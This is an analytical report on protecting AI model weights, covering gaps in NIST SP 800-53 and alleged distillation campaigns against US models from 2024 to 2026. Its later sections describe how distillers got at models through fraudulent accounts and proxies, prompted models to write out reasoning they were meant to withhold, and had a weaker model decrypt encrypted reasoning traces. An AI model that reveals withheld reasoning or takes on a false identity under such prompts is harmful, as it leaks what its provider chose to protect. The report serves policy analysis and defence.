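# Threats to AI model weights that NIST SP 800-53 does not address

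## Model weights and the NIST control catalog

NIST Special Publication 800-53 is the catalog of safeguards from which US federal agencies choose when they secure their information systems. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards agency, has issued it since 2005. The current edition, Revision 5, dates from September 2020, two years before ChatGPT, and NIST meant it for computers of every kind, from office networks to weapons systems and medical devices. Few companies at that time had to guard the weights of a frontier AI model, the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves. More companies do now, and they worry about theft by foreign intelligence services, among others. Whether the catalog's general safeguards are adequate for weights depends on the attack, so each attack needs to be checked against the catalog's text.

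### Weights, and where copies of them sit

To run a language model, software splits the incoming text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each into a list of numbers. The model combines those numbers with its weights by multiplication and addition, layer after layer, until it has a score for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The model's architecture fixes the order and size of these operations, and the weights hold everything the model learned in training.

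Someone who copies the weights and knows the architecture, which is usually in code and configuration files stored nearby, can run the model without the training data or the enormous amount of computing that training required. The only remaining expense is chips to run it on. The owner still has the original, so the theft may go unnoticed. The owner also cannot recall the copy, cut off someone who abuses it, or stop the thief from retraining it to remove its refusals. At two bytes per weight, a model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes, and one with a trillion takes up two terabytes, which fits on one ordinary disk.

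Most customers have no direct access to the weights. Their programs send requests to an API (application programming interface) and receive the model's output. An inference server, the software behind the API, loads the weights onto accelerators and answers the requests. Accelerators are GPUs or similar chips that do the model's multiplication. The weights have to be in the accelerators' own memory while the model runs.

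Training and deployment leave copies of a model's weights in many places. During training, software saves the weights to storage at intervals so that a crash does not waste weeks of work, and the backup system copies those files. When the model goes into service, the finished weights travel over a network to each data center that will run it. There the inference server reads them from local disks into accelerator memory, often splitting them across several chips because a large model does not fit on one. The weights can be encrypted in storage and on the network, but accelerators ordinarily compute on unencrypted numbers, so the weights have to be decrypted for use there.

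Weights can be stolen in different ways at each of these points. *Securing AI Model Weights*, the security company Irregular's summary of a report its chief executive wrote with the research institute RAND, puts the number of distinct attack vectors at 38. The report defines five security levels for protecting against them.

### How SP 800-53 is built

NIST SP 800-53, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), sorts its controls into 20 families, each with a two-letter code, such as AC for access control, PS for personnel security, and SC for system and communications protection. A control is one numbered safeguard within a family. Many controls have enhancements, which are numbered additions that make the control stronger or more specific. An organization that selects an enhancement must also implement the control it belongs to. Each control is followed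 by a discussion with explanations and examples. NIST intends the examples to illustrate the control, not to limit what it applies to.

The two controls most relevant to the direct copying of weights are in the SC family. SC-28 requires an organization to protect information at rest, meaning information stored on a disk or other component while it is not being processed or transmitted. SC-8 requires protection for information in transit over internal and external networks. The first enhancement to each control, SC-28(1) and SC-8(1), specifies cryptography as the means of protection. Neither control covers weights that an accelerator is using, because those weights are neither at rest nor in transit.

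Neither control mentions model weights or payroll records. SC-28 instead has a blank where the organization specifies which information at rest it will protect. NIST calls such blanks organization-defined parameters. Some let the organization enter any value, while others offer a list to choose from. The entries become part of the control, and NIST has assessors judge the implementation against the completed statement.

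Whether a control protects weights at all can depend on how the organization fills in its blanks. SC-8(1) lets the organization choose to prevent disclosure, detect changes, or both. A developer that chose only to detect changes could satisfy SC-8(1) while sending its weights over the network in a form any eavesdropper could read. SC-28 has a blank for the stored information to be protected, and a developer that listed only "customer records" there could pass an assessment with its weights unencrypted.

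### Baselines, tailoring and the system boundary

No organization implements the whole catalog. NIST's companion volume, *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53B, 2020), selects a set of controls for each of three system levels: low-impact, moderate-impact and high-impact. The organization rates the harm that would follow from a loss of confidentiality, of integrity and of availability, and the highest rating sets the level for the whole system. If the theft of a model's weights would do severe or catastrophic harm, the system that holds them is high-impact, even if a day-long outage would do little harm.

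NIST issued the current release of the catalog, 5.2.0, on August 27, 2025. The release added one control and two enhancements and revised the text of an existing enhancement. These changes concern software updates and patches, which an executive order had asked NIST to address, not model weights. FedRAMP's *Full Rev5 Control Reference*, an index that the federal program for authorizing cloud services builds from NIST's data file, lists 1,014 active controls and enhancements in this release.

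SP 800-53B marks each item selected for the high baseline with an "x" in a table, so readers have to count the items themselves. Secureframe, a company that sells compliance software, counted 370 controls and enhancements. The heuristiqs blog post *NIST Risk Management Framework SP 800-53 Security Controls* (2022) also gives 370, with 287 for the moderate baseline and 149 for the low. The 2022 count should still hold after the latest release, since NIST (2025) did not change the baselines.

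The high baseline, the strictest default, includes a little over a third of the catalog. Of the other 644 items, some serve only privacy, and the 37 program-management controls concern the organization as a whole. But many security measures are also outside the high baseline. For example, AC-4, the control on information flow, has 30 active enhancements, including filters on what may pass and detection of information that should not be moving. The high baseline includes only one, the enhancement on encrypted traffic.

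An organization starts with a baseline and adapts it to its own system, which NIST calls tailoring. It fills in the parameters, removes controls that do not apply, substitutes others where a control is impractical, and adds controls where its risks call for them. A group of organizations with the same kind of system can tailor a baseline once and publish the adjustments as an overlay for all of them to use. NIST is developing a series of overlays for AI, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS)*, which lists model weights among the components it addresses.

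NIST also assumes, in setting the baselines, that systems are networked and general-purpose, have many users, and hold information that stays useful for days or weeks. It does not assume that insider threats or advanced persistent threats (skilled, well-funded attackers who get in and stay in) are present in the organization. Where either is present, NIST expects the organization to need further controls from the catalog. A company with frontier weights has to plan for both, so by NIST's own account the high baseline alone is probably not enough.

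All these controls apply within a system boundary, which encloses the components that one organization authorizes and is responsible for. Deciding where the boundary lies takes some judgment when a developer rents its machines. The provider may manage the guards, locks and disks, and the developer can then inherit those protections as what NIST calls common controls. NIST warns the inheriting party to check the parameters, since the provider may use a weaker setting for the same control. The organization can bind suppliers and customers outside the boundary by contract, but it cannot configure their machines.

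### Who has to follow it

The catalog is mandatory for federal information systems, which NIST defines to include systems run by an agency's contractor or by another organization on the agency's behalf. National security systems follow separate instructions that draw on the same controls. Other organizations may choose to use the catalog, and NIST encourages private companies to consider it.

SP 800-53 does not generally bind private AI developers. A developer that runs a model for a federal agency must apply the catalog to the system that does this work, but the cluster where it trained the model can easily fall outside that system's boundary, even though the same weights were once stored there. Following SP 800-53 is therefore voluntary for most of the weights that a thief would want.

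SP 800-53 is the sensible text to test against threats to model weights. Auditors and cloud providers already use its control numbers, and NIST publishes mappings from them to the international security standard ISO/IEC 27001. If a legislature or a large customer wanted to require security for weights, SP 800-53 would be an obvious place to start, and which attacks it covers would then matter a good deal.

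### Four verdicts

Holding an attack against the catalog can end in four ways. The table sets them out with the remedy that each one points to.

| Verdict | When it applies | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Covered | A control in the high baseline, properly applied, addresses the attack | Doing what the baseline already requires |
| Unselected control | The catalog has a suitable control, but the high baseline does not require it | Adding the control, by tailoring or in an overlay |
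| Missing control | No existing control's wording reaches the attack, but NIST could write one that does | A new control or enhancement |
| Beyond the catalog | Nothing the operator does inside its system boundary could stop the loss | Means other than controls, such as law or diplomacy |

Deciding whether a control covers an attack starts with the control's text, because titles are misleading and the discussion under a control can describe a measure that the control does not require. Some of the blanks in the text are so wide that almost any measure would fit, so a generous reader could declare every attack covered. A workable test is to fill in the blanks sensibly for a system that holds weights, and then to count the attack as covered if, and only if, an assessor would have to fail a system that lacked the measure that counters it.

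The next step is to check whether SP 800-53B includes the control in its high baseline. The high baseline is the most favorable test of the catalog, because a developer that rated its system moderate would start with 83 fewer controls and control enhancements.

The last issue is the boundary, which requires identifying where the loss could be stopped. That may not be where it happens. In distillation, a customer trains a rival model on answers bought from the provider. The training takes place on the customer's own machines, where the provider can't apply controls. Whether the provider could have acted earlier, while it was sending the answers, is a separate and often harder question.

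NIST has shown that it can add a control to the catalog within weeks. In October 2023 it opened a two-week comment period on a proposed new control, and it issued the release on November 7. It could do the same for an attack that falls under "missing control", provided that somebody knows what the control should require.

### A stolen backup disk

If a burglar steals a disk from the site where a developer stores backups of its weights, SC-28 covers the theft, provided the organization has filled in the control's blank with "model weights". SC-28(1) adds that the organization must use cryptography to prevent disclosure on the media it names, which should include backup disks. An assessor who found a readable copy of the weights on such a disk would have to fail the system.

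SP 800-53 covers the theft of a disk that holds model weights. SP 800-53B includes SC-28 (protection of information at rest) and SC-28(1) (cryptographic protection) in both the moderate and high baselines, and Secureframe lists encryption of information at rest as a typical requirement of the moderate baseline. The burglar tries to read the disk outside the system boundary, but the developer encrypted it while it was inside, and it stays encrypted after it is stolen.

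To apply the control properly, the developer must encrypt the backups as well as the primary storage, and keep the key somewhere other than on the disk or in the same cabinet. A separate control, SC-12, covers key management, and the high baseline also selects it. If the burglar still gets readable weights, someone failed to carry out a requirement that was already in the catalog.

SC-28 would not stop an administrator who is entitled to read the weights from copying them to her own disk, because the storage system decrypts files for people with her permissions. The high baseline includes least privilege (AC-6) and separation of duties (AC-5), which reduce the number of people with such access, though probably not to zero. Dual authorization (AC-3(2)) is better suited to this threat because it requires two people to approve certain actions, and a developer could specify "export of model weights"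 as one of them. However, no baseline in SP 800-53B includes AC-3(2). This is consistent with NIST's statement that the baselines do not assume insider threats.

### The objection from generality

One objection to this approach is that NIST made the controls general on purpose. NIST describes them as, with few exceptions, "policy-, technology-, and sector-neutral", and wants each organization to work out how they apply to its own technology. SC-28 does not mention payroll records, yet nobody concludes that payroll records are exposed, so the absence of the word "weights" should not count for more. Organizations are also meant to select controls from the catalog, and NIST tells them to supplement the baseline whenever their risks exceed its assumptions. On this view, an AI developer that adopts the high baseline and then loses its weights to an insider is at fault for failing to tailor the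 controls.

Much of this argument is right. Searching the catalog for AI vocabulary is not a valid way to find gaps, and a control's blanks need to be filled in sensibly before the control is judged. An "unselected control" verdict means that the right control exists but the high baseline omits it, so the fault is in the default selection rather than the catalog.

Defaults still matter because NIST requires an organization to account for every control in the baseline it has selected. If the organization drops one, it must record its reasons in the system's security plan, and responsible officials must approve them. There is no such list to work through for controls outside the baseline. The organization is supposed to identify the ones it needs through its own risk assessment, and if the assessment overlooks a risk, the plan does not show the omission. Assessors then examine what the plan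 contains, so in practice the default baseline is what organizations implement and assessors assess.

This reply assumes that organizations seldom add controls that they aren't required to add. That assumption is much more plausible for a contractor that hosts someone else's model and wants authorization quickly than for a company with billions of dollars in its weights, which has strong reasons to go beyond the minimum.

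The objection also has less force further down the table. An organization can quickly add an unselected control through tailoring, at least on paper. Where no control's wording covers the attack, the organization has to design its own safeguard. Two developers may then design quite different ones, and an assessor has no common text to hold them to. Tailoring does not help where the operator has nothing inside its boundary to configure.

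## Distillation campaigns against US models, 2024 to 2026

A developer can lose much of what makes its weights valuable through distillation, even if nobody steals the weights. Developers routinely distill their own models, using a large one (the teacher) to train a smaller one (the student) that is cheaper to run. The dispute is over rivals who buy access to another developer's model, often under false names, and use it as the teacher. Since early 2025, US developers, and later the US government, have accused Chinese companies of doing this to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok.

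### From prompts to a trained student

The developer first chooses a skill for the student to learn, such as fixing software bugs, and writes or generates thousands of prompts that exercise it. A program sends the prompts to the teacher, stores the replies and discards the bad ones, such as code that fails its tests. The developer then fine-tunes the student, which means continuing its training on the remaining examples until it tends to answer as the teacher did.

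Distillation can use modest amounts of data. The Reuters article *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (The Straits Times, November 2026) describes one case. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University picked about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and used a second OpenAI model to translate them. They used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to train Qwen2.5-72B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

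A model's replies are more useful as training data if they include the reasoning trace, the working it writes before its answer, because the trace shows the student model a way to reach that answer. Providers therefore have a reason to hide traces from customers. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who helps build open models, suggests in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* (February 2026) that fear of distillation probably made Google hide Gemini's traces soon after it started showing them.

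Fine-tuning on text uses the same objective as ordinary language-model training. For a prompt *x* and a teacher's answer made of the tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, the developer adjusts the student's weights θ to minimize

$$L_{\text{text}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $p_\theta$ is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's next token, after the prompt and the tokens so far. The loss falls as the student finds the teacher's actual words more likely.

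The older, stricter form of distillation uses all the probabilities the teacher computed, including those for tokens it did not pick:

$$L_{\text{match}}(\theta) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \sum_{v \in V} p_T(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \, \log \frac{p_T(v \mid x, y_{<t})}{p_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Here $p_T$ is the teacher's probability and *V* is the whole vocabulary, often 100,000 tokens or more. Suppose the teacher gives "rose" a probability of 0.6, "increased" 0.3 and "grew" 0.1, and then outputs "rose". The first objective trains the student only to predict "rose", while the second also trains it to match the teacher's probabilities for "increased" and "grew".

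An API usually returns the chosen tokens and at most the scores of a few leading candidates, so customers can't compute the second loss. Lambert makes this point and prefers the term "training on synthetic data" for what people now do with APIs. But if the teacher picks its tokens at random according to its own probabilities, the average of the first loss over many answers equals the average of the second plus a constant that doesn't depend on the student. A customer can therefore make up for the hidden probabilities by buying more answers.

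A developer can also use the teacher as a grader. In reinforcement learning, the student attempts a task several times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A program can score arithmetic or code, but scoring an essay or a research plan takes judgment, so a developer can send the attempt to the teacher with a list of criteria. The student then learns to produce what the teacher rates highly without training on the teacher's own attempts.

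### Anthropic's account of February 2026

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of running over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the exchanges, and Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, for over 3.4 million. DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounted for just over 150,000.

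According to Anthropic, MiniMax wanted Claude's skill at programming and using software tools. Moonshot wanted the same skills, along with data analysis and computer vision, and later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. DeepSeek used Claude as a grader of the kind described above. It also asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind an answer Claude had already completed and write out that reasoning step by step. The reconstruction may not match Claude's original reasoning, but it can still serve as a training example.

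Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the developers used commercial proxy services that resell access. These services spread their traffic over many accounts and several cloud platforms, and replaced any account that Anthropic banned. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. The average was about 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach. Anthropic says it identified the campaigns by the pattern across accounts, which combined a huge volume of requests on a few narrow skills with near-identical prompts arriving tens of thousands of times.

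Anthropic attributed the campaigns with "high confidence", based on IP addresses, request metadata, infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same actors. It says it traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific DeepSeek researchers and matched Moonshot's metadata to the public profiles of senior staff. It compared the timing of MiniMax's campaign with the company's published product plans. That campaign was still running when Anthropic noticed it. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

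Other US companies had seen similar activity. *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* (Just Security, 2026) reports that Microsoft's security researchers observed people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API in 2024. In February 2026, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs from US models and bypass OpenAI's access restrictions, and Google's threat analysts described attempts to distill Gemini.

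### What the US agencies found

The US government also made this accusation in 2026. In an April memo, Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, accused mostly China-based actors of "industrial-scale" campaigns, as Axios reported in *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On September 8, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It names six companies, which the agencies say took billions of tokens from US models through millions of requests.

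| Company | When | Source models (selection) | Models or skills it built |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Claude 3.7 and Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 previews, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Grok 4 | R1 and V3 |
| Moonshot AI | Since at least mid-2025 | Claude Fable 5, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Kimi K2 and K3 |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude 4 models, GPT-5 | Qwen models |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Pro | M2 |
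| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 | Step 4 |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 | Step-by-step reasoning |

The agencies consider distillation the core of these companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement". They also call DeepSeek's well-known $5.6 million training cost misleading, because it leaves out the cost of data obtained by distillation.

Much of the advisory describes how the companies got access. They bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. They also used "transfer stations", gray-market proxies that hide where a request comes from. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that these proxies resell access at a fraction of the official price. Central software stripped identifying details from requests and switched to another route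 when a provider blocked one. The companies also checked the quality of the answers in case a provider had begun to tamper with them. MiniMax gave Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, instructions meant to make it treat itself as a MiniMax product.

### How good the evidence is

All of these claims come from the companies that lost the data or from a government in open rivalry with China. Anthropic used the same post to argue for export controls on chips, a policy it already supported. It published its conclusions and described the kinds of evidence behind them, but released no logs that an outsider could examine.

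The two accounts are also not fully independent. Both include MiniMax's switch to a new Claude model within 24 hours and the prompts asking a model to narrate its reasoning, so the agencies may have repeated Anthropic on these points. The lists of source models and the charges against StepFun and Z.AI go beyond the February post. They deserve a closer look because an outsider can check some of them against release dates.

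The entry on DeepSeek fails this check as it stands. DeepSeek first released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, and at least eight of the twelve source models listed in the entry came out after that. Part of the discrepancy arises because DeepSeek kept using both names for later versions. It released V3-0324 in March 2025, R1-0528 in May, V3.1 in August and V3.2 in December. Claude 3.7 and the Gemini 2.5 previews could have contributed to R1-0528. OpenAI released GPT-5 in early August, only two weeks before V3.1 came out, so V3.2 is more likely to have been trained on its outputs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out at the end of September, so of these versions only V3.2 could have been trained on its outputs.

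That explains the model names but not the dates. The agencies place DeepSeek's collection between late 2024 and mid-2025, when neither GPT-5 nor Claude Sonnet 4.5 was available. Either the period is too short or the list includes models from later campaigns. The entry also weakly supports the agencies' claim about cost. The $5.6 million figure comes from DeepSeek's report on the first V3, and most of the listed models came out too late to have reduced its cost.

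The claim that Moonshot used Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3 has a similar problem. Kratsios had already made the claim in July, as NDTV reported in *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI*. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026, according to SAN's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*, and Moonshot presented K3 on July 16. Five weeks is very little time to collect data, train on it, test the result and release it. Lambert's *How distillation is used today* concludes that Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3 as a teacher. An effect is still possible, because fine-tuning comes late in a model's development and a well-prepared team could add fresh data near the end. Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers saw no evidence for the charge.

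K3 sometimes introduced itself as Claude. Ryan Greenblatt of the safety group Redwood Research found a significant share of such answers in a statistical analysis, according to The Insider's Russian report *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. This is reasonable evidence that K3's training data included text from Claude. It doesn't identify Fable 5 as the source, because the earlier Kimi K2.5 was already calling itself Claude in January, according to Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*. Some of the text may also have come from the open web, where people often post Claude's answers.

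Request counts may overstate distillation, because a provider cannot assume that all heavy traffic from a proxy is used for training. Lawfare points out that Chinese students, professors, hobbyists and ordinary programmers also use the transfer stations, since they have no lawful way to reach US models. Anthropic's count could also be too low, because the company could only count the accounts it found.

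The agencies say the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) points out that being aware of the campaigns is not the same as directing them. According to SecureWorld, the agencies inferred this awareness and did not document it.

Large campaigns probably took place, since several US companies described them separately and Anthropic based its attribution on more than one kind of evidence. It is much less certain which US model contributed to which Chinese one.

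### Replies from China

The six companies have said almost nothing. None responded to The Next Web, and *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US* (Shepard, 2026) reports no immediate reply. On September 9, China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations groundless, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). It described distillation as a neutral, commonly used technique, accused Washington of double standards and threatened countermeasures if the US acts against Chinese firms. Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) quotes a foreign ministry spokeswoman crediting China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength". *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the state newspaper Global Times, objects that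 the agencies gave no evidence.

The ministry had taken the same position on Kimi K3. According to the introductory note in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, a translation by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, the ministry flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled US models while arguing that distillation is widespread in both countries. Both claims could be true, but the second does not support the first.

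The charge that US companies apply a double standard has more substance. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* (2026) notes that Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that his company xAI had used OpenAI's output to train its models. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* reports that the US start-up Thinking Machines began fine-tuning its own model on text from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. This was legal because Moonshot gives its weights away, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their outputs to train competitors. The technique is the same, so the US complaint has to be about broken terms of use and false identities.

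### How much capability a student gains

The first careful studies found that imitation was shallow. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) examined open models trained on ChatGPT's answers. The models picked up ChatGPT's style, persona and habit of following instructions, but improved little at facts, programming or problem solving. Human raters often failed to notice the difference. The paper concluded that imitation could not easily remove the advantage of a company with a strong base model.

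Reasoning traces can make distillation more effective, though the gain varies by task. *The Distillation Game* (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, on outputs from mid-range Claude, GPT and Gemini models. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the student got under 1 percent right before this training, 3.4 percent after training on questions and bare answers, and between 52 and 55 percent when the training also included the reasoning. On MATH, a set of competition problems, it got 11.3 percent with bare answers and between 12.1 and 16.3 percent with traces. The most likely explanation is that the traces taught the student to write out its working before answering, which helps a small model with grade-school arithmetic but is not enough for hard mathematics.

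Distillation can transfer some narrow skills almost completely. *Floor, Ceiling, and the Fusion Gap* (2026), a study of which sentences readers pay attention to, combined the judgments of five leading models on 10,000 documents and trained a student model with 8 billion weights on the scores. The student kept 90 percent of the five models' combined advantage over a simple baseline, and a much smaller student kept 63 percent. These results cover one task with one kind of output, so the 90 percent is not a general rate of transfer.

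The choice of teacher affects a student model in ways that model rankings don't predict. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) compares three students trained from the same tiny Qwen model with the same recipe. The student of a reasoning model scored 75.1 on summarization, while the student of a much larger model scored 71.0. The larger model's student was the best of the three at classification but the least faithful to its source on short articles. The larger teacher's data had gone through an extra commercial step that generated more examples, so size alone may not account for the difference.

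The harm to a provider from releasing full probabilities seems to depend on the student's size. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), distribution matching improved a student with 0.6 billion weights by 4.3 points on olympiad mathematics and 3.7 on programming. At 4 billion weights the gain in mathematics was zero, and at 8 billion the student got a point worse. The 4-billion student was solving only 48 percent of the olympiad problems, so it still had plenty of room to improve. If the pattern holds for much larger students, which nobody has shown, hiding the probabilities does little to hinder a well-funded rival.

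How far these results apply to Moonshot or MiniMax is disputed, because their models are hundreds of times larger and go through long training after any distillation. Interconnects calls DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible. For Moonshot and MiniMax, Lambert estimates a total of 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 per exchange. He thinks that much data could meaningfully improve a model. By comparison, the fine-tuning set for Olmo 3, an open model he worked on, has 20 billion tokens. If exchanges averaged 1,000 tokens instead, the total would be about 16 billion, which is more consistent with the agencies' "billions of tokens" for all six companies.

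*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a blog post by a researcher at the US developer Zyphra, raises a more basic doubt. It treats distilled data as a head start that gets a model to the point where it sometimes solves a problem, after which reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts brings the large gains. DeepSeek trained one version of R1 by reinforcement learning alone, though the result was less efficient and somewhat odd. Lambert agrees that distillation matters less than it used to, and adds that builders of open models have often found a smaller model to be a better teacher than the strongest one. Both men work for organizations that train on other models' outputs, so they are not neutral either, but they have direct experience of the work.

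*Communicative On-Policy Distillation* (November 2026) weakens this argument a little. The researchers let small agents consult a stronger model in ordinary text, then trained the agents on their own attempts, using the advice as a guide. Working without help after training, the agents with 4 billion and 9 billion weights scored about 4 to 10 points higher than before on two programming benchmarks. In the researchers' own test environment, the full method scored 59.8, plain imitation of the teacher's replies 55.4, and consultation without the distillation step 47.5. So a teacher available only through an API can still help a model learn from its own attempts, at least if the model is small.

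Reuters reviewed more than 300 academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents from China and found that distillation from US models had moved from university experiments into ordinary industrial use. Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in languages other than Chinese, then refining and scoring it before training smaller Qwen models on it. A team from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the delivery company Meituan had GPT-4o write plans for groups of AI agents so that a smaller model could learn to do the planning. A former Alibaba engineer said distillation appeals to companies because they pay once for an expensive answer and can keep training on it.

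The Reuters documents matter because they come from the Chinese side rather than from the companies that complain, but they do not support everything in the advisory. Researchers who publish their methods are not hiding them, and several of the projects used GPT-4o, which was no longer a frontier model by 2026. Government papers encourage distillation to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but they do not tell companies to distill American models. A US official told Reuters that Washington regards distillation as the main reason China is catching up, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

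The researchers' view seems closer to the truth than the agencies' description of distillation as "core". Distillation can quickly give a student model a particular skill, especially one it barely has, and it avoids paying experts to write examples. It does not supply a base model, computing power or the engineering for large-scale reinforcement learning. Kevin Xu, in Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, expects that losing access would be a temporary setback and hurt small independent companies most. Still, a few months' head start in a valuable skill can be worth a great deal to a competitor, and no published experiment has measured that head start in models of this size.

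### Authenticated requests and ordinary answers

In the reported campaigns, distillers obtained their data through customer accounts, without breaking into any system. A customer opens an account and receives a key. For each request, the provider's server checks that the key is valid, runs the model and returns the text over an encrypted connection. The distiller takes this output, which the account is entitled to receive. The weights remain in the provider's data center, encrypted in storage as SC-28(1) requires. *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* (2025), from NSDPI, a University of Virginia institute, describes DeepSeek's suspected theft of actual weights as unlikely but impossible to rule out.

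Registering an account under a false name and location gives it no extra privileges, though the lie may well matter in court. A truthful customer who sent the same prompts would receive much the same answers and could train the same student model on them, in breach of the provider's terms.

The agencies nevertheless describe the campaigns in terms used for intrusions. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists stages such as privilege escalation and exfiltration, which the agencies took from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalog of attacks on AI systems. The campaigns come closest to a break-in when a prompt gets a model to write out reasoning its provider meant to withhold. The prompt gives the account no new rights on the server, and the text arrives through the same channel as any other answer.

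In Anthropic's example of a suspicious prompt, the user asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its complete reasoning. Thousands of honest customers presumably send similar prompts every day. The prompt becomes part of a distillation campaign only if the customer trains a model on the reply, which happens on the customer's own machines.

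## Defences against distillation and the limits of a provider's reach

A provider's defenses against distillation have to work before the answer leaves its servers. In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that US developers detect suspicious prompts, accounts and networks; subtly alter the answers that suspected distillers receive; and share information with other model providers, cloud platforms and resellers of API access. Developers have also begun to withhold their models' reasoning traces. All of these measures affect some honest customers too.

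### Checking identities and watching accounts

After the campaigns it disclosed in February 2026, Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programs and start-ups, the routes most often used to set up fraudulent accounts. Students and small companies therefore have to prove more to get access. The checks have a limited effect on proxy services with a supply of false names. Just Security reports that these services replaced banned accounts within hours.

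Some signs of distillation appear only when a provider compares accounts. Anthropic found that DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times. The agencies suggest watching for subscriptions with far more use than their price would imply, new accounts that go straight to their maximum usage, and traffic on the scale of a large company. A start-up that moved its whole product to a new model overnight would show at least two of these signs, so a provider that banned accounts on these signs alone would lose legitimate customers.

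Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts, sometimes less than two hours after a campaign began, according to *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* on the French site KultureGeek. OpenAI acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts every week, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*. These figures may mean that detection works well, or that a new account costs a distiller very little.

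OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began sharing information about distillers in the spring, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. This helps against a campaign that spreads its requests over several companies so that each sees only a small part. It also means one company's mistake could lock an honest customer out of all three.

### Locking up the reasoning trace

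OpenAI and Anthropic withhold a model's full reasoning trace from customers, but the model may need the trace later in the same conversation. Both companies encrypt the trace and send it to the customer's program, which returns it with the next request. The provider then decrypts the trace on its own server for the model to read, and does not have to store it between requests.

Encrypting reasoning traces has a weakness, because a model that can read a trace can also repeat it. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, a paper of August 2026, tested this on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. The researchers gave an encrypted trace from a frontier model to a weaker model from the same company, which wrote it out in plain text. The attacks stopped working after the researchers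 told the providers about them.

Distillers had also found that they could manipulate a model into revealing its reasoning. In July, OpenAI saw over 4,000 users send 16,000 requests that followed an extraction pattern, and it linked people associated with Moonshot to the core of the campaign. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* explains that the operators extracted the reasoning this way, without breaking the encryption or getting into a database.

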